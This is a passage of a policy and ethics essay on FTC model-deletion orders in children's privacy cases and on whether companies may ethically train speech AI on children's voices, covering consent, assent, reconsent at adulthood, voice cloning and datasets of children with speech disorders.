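| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Food, weight and activity | Yes | Data without parental consent | Yes | No use of old data without parental consent |
| Edmodo, 2023 | School accounts | Yes | Data without parental consent or school authorisation | Yes, if built with such data | No use of old data without permission |
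| Ring, 2023 | Home video | Not singled out | Annotated video and face templates from before March 2018 | Yes, unless infeasible | Consent before staff review new video for training |
| Alexa, 2023 | Voice and location | Yes, with adults' | Data users or parents ask to delete; inactive child profiles | No | No training on deleted data |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Shoppers' faces | Not singled out | Images from the face recognition system | Yes, including third parties' | Five-year ban on using face recognition |

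### Why Amazon kept its Alexa models

The FTC did not explain in the orders why it let Amazon keep the Alexa models but made other companies destroy theirs, so any explanation is an inference. One likely reason is that the government accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings too long and not fully deleting them, not of recording children without permission. If Amazon trained a model on a recording while it was entitled to hold that recording, the model is not clearly a product of the violation. WW and Edmodo allegedly lacked valid permission from the start, so the problem affected everything they built with the data.

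That reason does not apply to the transcripts that Amazon allegedly kept after parents had deleted the recordings. If Amazon trained a model on those transcripts, the model would be much like those the FTC made other companies destroy.

The disruption that deletion would cause probably also mattered. Cambridge Analytica and the Ever app had both shut down by the time of the orders. Ring's order covered models developed from recordings at least five years old, and Ring had probably replaced those models. By contrast, destroying Alexa's current models could have interrupted a service that millions of people used, and Amazon could afford to fight such a demand in court. Amazon and its subsidiary Ring settled within about a month of each other, so a change in FTC policy is unlikely to explain why their settlements differed.

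If cost determined whether the FTC could get a model deleted, the agency has succeeded mainly where deletion had the least effect. A company planning to train on children's recordings might conclude that it is safer to make its model too important to delete.

### TikTok and other recent cases

On 21 August 2026, TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, agreed to pay $400 million to settle a COPPA lawsuit that the government had filed in 2024. The government alleged that the companies knowingly let children under 13 use regular accounts, collected their data without parents' consent, ignored parents' requests to delete accounts, and kept accounts they knew belonged to children (Ortutay, 2026, *TikTok settles children's privacy suit with DOJ for $400 million*).

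According to Sasipornkarn's *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case* (2026), the Justice Department did not specify any action against TikTok beyond the payment. No requirement to delete children's data or destroy models has been reported. TikTok is paying about 270 times as much as WW did, but it can apparently keep any recommendation software it trained on what children watched.

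TikTok's existing duties may even shrink, because it owes $100 million of the total only once a court cancels a 2019 consent order against its predecessor, Musical.ly. The government had accused TikTok of violating that order. Axios' *Scoop* reports that TikTok did not admit wrongdoing and the Justice Department credited it with stronger safeguards for young users and more parental oversight since 2024. Those changes may protect children who use the app now, but they don't affect models trained on the data of children who used it earlier.

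Other recent settlements over children's data also appear to have no terms about models. Disney agreed to pay $10 million for failing to label some YouTube videos as made for children. The National Law Review lists terms that include notifying parents, getting their consent and reviewing how Disney labels its videos, but none about models. Melton's *FTC Order Underscores Growing Focus on Children's Privacy* reports that the FTC's proposed order against Illuminate Education, a school software company that had a data breach, requires it to delete unnecessary data and improve its security.

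The FTC's 2025 case against Apitor, a robot toy maker, was about another company's software collecting children's locations through the toy's app. None of these three cases was mainly about training AI, so they don't show that the FTC has given up model deletion. The TikTok case would have suited model deletion better, because a recommendation system depends on data about what its users watch.

### Does the FTC have the power?

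Five of the six companies agreed to destroy their models, and Cambridge Analytica did not contest the order. Companies that settle with the FTC normally neither admit nor deny the allegations. Edmodo and Ring also waived any right to challenge the validity of their orders. Because none of the six companies contested deletion, a company that refused could still argue that the FTC had no power to require it.

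That argument would draw on AMG Capital Management v. FTC, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in April 2021. The FTC had won $1.27 billion from a payday lending business under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets courts issue permanent injunctions. The Court ruled that section 13(b) does not let the FTC obtain money, such as customer refunds or a company's unlawful profits, reasoning that the section is about stopping present or future violations rather than making up for past ones.

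The ruling does not directly forbid an order to destroy a model, because destruction isn't a payment. But a company could argue that the order works the same way, by taking away something the company gained from a past violation. The name "algorithmic disgorgement" helps that argument, because disgorgement normally means handing over profits. The FTC could answer that the violation continues as long as the company benefits from the model, so an order to destroy it is an ordinary injunction.

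The FTC's answer seems stronger in a COPPA case, because the Act covers the use of children's information as well as its collection. In the Meta case, the judge found that a company may need parental consent to use data it already holds. A court would still have to decide whether running a trained model counts as using the information it was trained on. That is more plausible if the model has memorised the information.

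The FTC can also act without section 13(b) by issuing an order through its own administrative process, as it did against Cambridge Analytica. For violations of the COPPA Rule, the government can seek civil penalties, and section 19 of the FTC Act lets a court grant relief needed to redress harm to consumers. It is also undecided whether that relief can include destroying a model. A settlement can avoid the problem. In the Ring order, the company agreed to pay $5.8 million without making the FTC go through the longer administrative process it might otherwise have needed to get the money.

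### Orders in Europe

No European data protection authority appears to have published a decision ordering a company to erase a general AI model because of the data used to train it. The EDPB said in 2024 that authorities could do so if the measure was proportionate. Authorities have, however, ordered the deletion of biometric data. In 2019, the UK regulator told the tax authority, HMRC, to delete the voiceprints of about five million callers who had not properly consented. Each voiceprint belonged to one caller, so HMRC could delete them without destroying the software that had computed them.

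### Is it right to destroy the whole model?

The main argument for making a company delete its model is that the company loses little if it deletes only the training data. Suppose a company trains a recogniser on children's recordings without asking their parents. If a regulator later makes it delete the audio, the recogniser still works as well as before. A competitor that paid families for permission would have spent more for the same result. EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* defends model deletion by arguing that a business should not profit further from models built with illegally obtained data.

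A large enough fine could also remove the company's gain while leaving a useful model in service. But a regulator would have to work out how much of the model's value came from the children's recordings, which is difficult even with the company's help. Destroying the model avoids that calculation and also removes anything the model has memorised about a child.

The phrase "in whole or in part" can make the remedy disproportionate. If the dinosaur company trained on 5,000 hours of speech and 30 minutes came from a visiting child whose parents had not agreed, it would have to delete the model over 0.01% of the data. If the model is a fine-tuned recogniser, the company can remove the half hour and repeat the fine-tuning at little cost. Retraining a very large model from scratch could cost far more than the harm justifies.

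A regulator deciding whether to order a model deleted would do better to consider how many children were affected, whether the company knew, and what retraining would cost than to exempt any model with only a tiny share of unlawful data. Under a fixed threshold, companies could avoid deletion by mixing children's recordings into a larger collection. If retraining is too expensive, the regulator could require unlearning and a penalty instead, though the company might then keep some of the benefit.

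Deleting a model can also harm people who had no part in the violation. A school might lose its reading tutor mid-year, and pupils with speech disorders might have no good alternative. The usual 90-day deadline may leave enough time to replace a fine-tuned recogniser, but not always enough to test the replacement on the children who depend on it most. A court could let the company run the old model until a replacement is ready, but bar it from selling the old model to new customers.

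Compliance is harder to check because the orders rely mainly on sworn statements. Anyone who lies in one can be prosecuted, but the statements don't show the FTC which models the company trained on the data. The Edmodo order helps somewhat by letting the government demand documents and question staff, and by requiring the company to keep the records needed to show compliance. But the sworn statement goes to the FTC, so a parent whose child used Edmodo has no direct way to learn whether the company had a model to destroy.

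The wording also may not cover later models. If the dinosaur company destroys its recogniser but has already trained a smaller model to imitate it, the company could argue that it did not develop the smaller model "using" the children's information. The Cambridge Analytica order deals with this better because it covers any work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. The next order over children's recordings could use that wording and require the company to list every model it trained on the recordings, every model derived from those, and any copies held by other companies.

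## Is training on children's voices ethical?

A company can follow COPPA and the GDPR and still treat a child unfairly. Both laws let a parent agree to training, but neither gives a reason why the parent's agreement should be enough when the model may still be in use after the child has grown up, or specifies what the company owes the child in return.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions about children and requires adults to give weight to children's own views. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* applies both principles to digital products, as guidance that does not bind courts. It asks governments to consider all of a child's rights together and to ensure that companies consult children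 when they develop products. Because best interests are only "a" primary consideration, a company may weigh its own interests too, but it should be able to explain how the training benefits children.

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, updated in 2025, lists ten requirements for AI. Two of them, protecting children's data and making sure AI includes children, can conflict when the data are children's voices.

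### The harm of leaving children out

Speech software works worst for some of the children who need it most. A girl with cerebral palsy who finds typing hard may depend on speech to write a school essay, yet the software often gets her words wrong. A boy whose accent is rare in the training data has a similar problem. If recognising their speech requires training on recordings of children like them, a ban on such training would shut them out of services other children use every day. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that exclusion from digital technology can be a form of discrimination, and wants products that children with disabilities can use "without the need for adaptation".

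Medicine has the same problem. *Recommendations for the use of pediatric data in artificial intelligence* (Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers study children too little, and that software trained on adults may not work for them. It cites heart-scan software that appeared to work better on children when trained on children's scans.

Developers need some children's recordings, but that need doesn't by itself justify a toy maker keeping its customers' recordings, since paid volunteers could supply much of what a recogniser needs. A toy maker's archive may also contain little speech from the children it is supposed to help, because children will probably stop talking to a toy that can't recognise their speech.

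A company's customers may be more varied than volunteers, who tend to have spare time and live near a university. That is a good reason to ask customers for recordings, but it doesn't justify taking them without permission.

Muralidharan and colleagues would allow the use of children's data only where it meets a clear need of children. A company that cites children with speech disorders to justify its training should therefore be able to show that its recogniser makes fewer errors on their speech afterwards. A company that wants the recordings for a general chatbot would struggle to meet this condition.

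### What a parent can agree to

Parents decide for young children because someone has to, and because parents usually know and care about what is good for their children. Their authority is wide, but its purpose is to protect the child's interests until the child can decide. Training a model on a child's voice mainly benefits other people, and the company may be unable to undo it later. On this view, a parent's consent is necessary but not sufficient.

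*When Children Become Adults* (Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden, 2016) makes this argument about biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research. It relies on a child's "right to an open future", which means adults should not make unnecessary irrevocable decisions for the child.

One objection is that parents often make irrevocable decisions for their children. They choose a child's school, first language and country, and each of these affects her far more than a tiny change to a speech recogniser's weights. If parents may make these choices, it seems odd to stop them from donating a recording of her asking for a joke.

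A family has to choose a language and a school for a child, but nobody has to train a model on a particular child's voice. Much of the permanence is also the company's choice, because it can retrain regularly and leave out recordings that parents have withdrawn. The objection is therefore fairly strong for a recogniser that the company replaces every few months, but weak for a voice generator that anyone can download, because the company can't recall the copies.

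### How medical research asks the child

Medical researchers normally need a parent's permission and also seek the child's assent, meaning the child's active agreement. Merely failing to object does not count as assent. Under the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Requirements for permission by parents or guardians and for assent by children* (2020), an independent review board decides whether the children in a study can assent, considering their age, maturity and psychological state.

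The board does not have to require assent if the children are too young to consult, or if the research offers them an important health benefit that they can't get elsewhere. It can also waive assent whenever it could waive an adult's consent. The health exception would almost certainly not cover a toy maker training its toy dinosaur to understand jokes.

Some speech researchers already get children's assent. The MyST pupils gave theirs, as did the children in a collection of speech to voice assistants used in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026). Doing this takes effort, and *Best Practices and Considerations for Child Speech Corpus Collection and Curation* (2025) warns that getting a review board's approval can take months.

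The value of a five-year-old's assent is debatable. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) reports that children aged 6 to 11 approached AI toys as social actors in design sessions. A child who thinks of a toy dinosaur as a friend may happily let it "remember" her voice without realising that a company would keep the recording. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* goes further, stating that children "cannot meaningfully consent to extensive data collection".

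A child's consent should not replace a parent's, but a child's refusal is easier to interpret. A six-year-old can dislike the idea of strangers listening to her without understanding model weights. Refusing does her no harm and deprives the company of only one child's recordings, so the company should accept her refusal even when her parents have agreed.

The comparison with medicine has limits. The US assent rules apply mainly to research that the federal government conducts or funds, and researchers often reuse children's medical records without asking again once they have removed the names. *The pediatric AI readiness framework* notes that institutional review, contracts and privacy law typically govern such reuse. The more important difference may be that a hospital usually needs a review board to approve its plan, whereas a toy maker can approve its own.

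### Asking again at 18

Giesbertz and colleagues describe four policies for handling samples from children who have grown up. The choice of policy matters because most people don't reply when contacted. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry*, about a US register of children treated with proton radiation, reports that 28 participants at one hospital had reached adulthood by December 2016. Six agreed to stay, two refused and 20 didn't reply. The table applies the four policies to those 28 people.

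| Policy | If the person does not reply | Participants kept |
|---|---|---|
| Thin opt-out: people may withdraw, but nobody contacts them | Keep the data | Up to 28 |
| Thick opt-out: contact everyone and offer withdrawal | Keep the data | 26 |
| Best-effort opt-in: ask everyone for consent | Keep the data | 26 |
| Strict opt-in: ask everyone for consent | Destroy the data | 6 |

The hospital had followed something close to the strict policy, removing people who did not respond to three attempts to contact them. Its review board then let it keep them.

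Giesbertz and colleagues recommend thick opt-out for most biobanks, because strict opt-in would mean destroying samples from many people who don't mind their use. They reject thin opt-out because people can't withdraw from something they don't know about. Where commercial interests are involved, they think strict opt-in may be more appropriate. Their view seems right for children's voices, because a company that treats silence as agreement profits when people don't read an email.

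According to *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking*, ethicists have reached no consensus on whether researchers must ask for consent again, and US biobanks increasingly ask review boards to waive the requirement. In a survey of 21 Japanese biobanks, 71% of the staff who responded thought renewed consent necessary, but only three of the 12 biobanks with children's samples had obtained it (Terui-Kohbata, Ueda and Yoshida, 2025, *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan*).

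To ask for renewed consent at 18, a toy maker would have to keep a six-year-old's recordings and contact details for 12 years. Deleting them after a year or two protects the child better. Renewed consent matters more for research archives that last for decades. Pupils whom the MyST team recorded when the project began in 2007 would now be in their late twenties.

### Who takes the risk and who gains

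The child bears the consequences if a recording leaks, while the company owns the recogniser and can sell it. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), from the UN technology agency ITU and signatories including UNICEF, counts training on children's data without consent as commercial exploitation. It doesn't address whether consent makes the exchange fair.

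Companies can argue that children get some benefit in return for their recordings, because the toy understands them better. But speech software takes time to improve, and a child may have outgrown the toy by then, so most of the benefit goes to later customers, who pay for it.

When a company pays families directly, the parent who gives permission also receives the money, which gives a poor family a reason to ignore a child's reluctance. The company could reduce this risk by paying a modest fixed sum into the child's savings, whether or not she finishes the session. It could also share the benefit more widely by giving schools free use of the speech recogniser, or by letting researchers use the recordings if the families agree.

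Some parents ask for nothing in return for their children's data. *Qualitative study on ethics in paediatric Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS) research* reports interviews with 14 guardians in Istanbul whose children had a dangerous inflammatory condition. The researchers were collecting genetic data to develop an AI tool for diagnosing and managing it. Solidarity was the most prominent theme. This is weak evidence that parents would feel the same about a toy company using children's data to develop products.

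### From the bedroom to the training set

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends more on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting it came from than on secrecy, an idea she calls contextual integrity. To judge a flow, one asks who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. When a girl asks her toy dinosaur why the sky is blue, her voice goes to the toy maker so that she can get an answer. If the company then trains a model on the recording, the voice and the child are the same, but engineers now receive the recording for a purpose unrelated to her question.

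One could object that this theory treats whatever is customary as moral. People once found it odd to let strangers stay in their homes, and in ten years parents may expect every toy to learn from their children. A company could create that expectation by training on recordings until families got used to it.

Nissenbaum argues that a new flow of information can be better than the customary one if it serves the purposes of the setting. Children go to school to learn, so using recordings of pupils reading aloud to improve an automated reading tutor may be acceptable. It is much harder to see how training a commercial speech recogniser on recordings from a child's bedroom serves the purposes of that setting.

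The Committee similarly says that data gathered for one purpose should be used only for that purpose. It allows an exception for use in another setting that could legitimately benefit "the child", if the use is transparent and the child or parent agrees. "The child" refers to the child whose data is used, so a benefit to future customers may not count.

### Cloned voices

Scammers can use a cloned voice to deceive a child's family. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a caller had demanded a ransom while she heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter crying. Her daughter was safe, and it isn't publicly known whether the voice was a clone or another girl's. A cloned voice could also make AI-generated sexual abuse material more convincing. UNICEF USA says that AI-generated sexual content victimises the children whose likeness it uses, though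 its warning covers likenesses in general.

These harms are serious, but they are a weaker argument against training than they first appear, because keeping one girl out of a training set would hardly protect her. Kim's team found that a generator can imitate someone it never trained on, so a criminal could use a short video from a parent's social media page.

The danger comes more from the archive than from the training itself, because an archive may hold hours of clear speech stored with a child's name and birth date. If a company trains a speech recogniser and then deletes the audio, a thief has little to clone. Developers of voice generators have a further responsibility, because training on many children may make a generator better at imitating all of them. A complete ban would still go too far, since a child who can't speak may want her communication device to sound like a child.

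### What parents and children have said

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019) provides the nearest evidence on toys. In a survey based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, it asked 195 parents of children under 13 which uses of smart-toy data they found acceptable. Their answers broadly matched COPPA's requirements, but varied with the toy and the type of information. The survey predates chatbot toys, but in the more recent Common Sense Media poll, the largest group of parents wanted an AI toy to save nothing.

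The UN committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries. One asked for "clarity about what really happens with my data". Most toy makers' privacy policies don't make this clear to adults, let alone children.

Adolescents seem to care less than their parents about being asked for permission again. *Paediatric biobanking for health* describes a Canadian study of 14- to 18-year-olds in which 50% of those recruited at a clinic and 55% of those recruited at schools thought it important that researchers contact them before reusing their samples. Among their parents, the figures were 64% and 63%. About half of the adolescents and half of the parents would allow continued use if researchers couldn't reach them.

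However, people can't object to the use of something they don't remember giving. Terui-Kohbata and colleagues cite interviews with 30 young Australians who had had cancer as children and whose tissue was in storage. Of these, 60% thought researchers should ask for consent again in adulthood, but 70% hadn't known that anyone had kept their tissue.

No child in these studies was asked whether a company may train AI on their voice. A toy maker could ask children this quite cheaply, and a review board would probably expect it to.

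### A paid collection for a reading tutor

Suppose a company pays 300 families to record their children reading aloud so it can train an AI reading tutor. The parents sign a form that names the product, each child agrees, and any child can stop at any time. Most objections to training on children's voices are much weaker in this case because the recordings were made for this purpose, the families benefit, and the tutor is meant to help pupils who read badly.

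The company should use children's recordings only in the ways it has permission to, even when broader use would be convenient. *PEDBench* (2026), which tests whether speech models detect mispronunciations, had consent to try commercial recognisers on children's recordings but not to publish the recordings, so it is keeping them private. Permission should also cover testing by outside companies. For one model, *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* had to upload each child's clip to another company's storage.

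The verdict would change if the company sold the recordings to a developer of voice generators without asking for permission again. It would also change if a teacher asked for volunteers in front of the class, because a seven-year-old can't easily refuse a teacher.

### Toy recordings that a company keeps by default

If a plush dinosaur keeps every recording of a child unless a parent finds the setting that turns this off, training AI models on those recordings is wrong even where it is lawful, because the child doesn't know about it and her parents may not either. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) warns that general privacy-policy terms may not amount to explicit consent to training.

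The company could address much of this by turning storage off by default. It could then invite families to record particular sessions, ask the child as well as the parent for consent, and delete the audio within a year. Those changes would make the project similar to the paid collection, and payment would make it more so. Adding only a right to withdraw at 18 would help very little, because the company would already have had years to use the recordings.

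*Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* recommends giving parents as much control as possible over recordings made at home. It also notes that researchers' promises of confidentiality do not apply where the law requires them to report suspected abuse. A toy maker whose staff listen to audio from children's bedrooms should decide in advance what staff will do if they hear a child being hurt.

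### A dataset of children with unusual speech

Children with speech disorders have the strongest claim to inclusion, but they may also be the easiest to identify. *Bridge2AI-Voice Pediatric Dataset* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can try to include children while managing the risk of identification. The project, which studies voice as a sign of illness, released data from 41,831 recordings of 656 participants aged 2 to 17. The recordings were made at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with consent from a parent or the participant.

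The Bridge2AI Voice pediatric release contains acoustic features but no original audio. The team dropped every second time slice from the most detailed features to make speakers harder to recognise. People listened to every free-speech recording before release to check for other voices and identifying details. According to PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse* (2026), the released data are for non-commercial research only, and researchers who want the audio need their institution's approval.

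These precautions make the data less useful for the girl who can't get a recogniser to understand her. The transcripts in the release come from Whisper, which probably makes many mistakes with disordered speech, and a recogniser trained on those transcripts would learn them. The dataset also leaves out children who don't speak and those who aren't proficient in English. If only non-commercial researchers may use the data, companies that make communication devices can't use it to improve their products.

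A fair compromise would let such a company train a recogniser for these children on the original audio, inside the hospital's systems, once a review board and the families had agreed. The consent procedure for *MindTS-MMD*, a dataset of Chinese children with Tourette syndrome, could be adapted for this. It separates the team's own use of raw recordings from the sharing of abstract descriptions with outsiders, and each child gave assent. The finished model also needs limits. *ChildVox* (2026) describes models of children's speech whose licence forbids surveillance, diagnosis and commercial use, although the licence cannot prevent misuse by people who ignore it.

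Letting participants withdraw their data remains the hardest promise to keep. Bensoussan's team removed one participant from the latest version of its dataset because that person's answers carried a high risk of identifying them, but researchers who downloaded the earlier version may still have the data. Muralidharan and colleagues say families should be told at enrolment if data can't be removed after training. Parents of a child with a rare disorder may feel unable to refuse, so they should get that warning before anyone asks them to sign.
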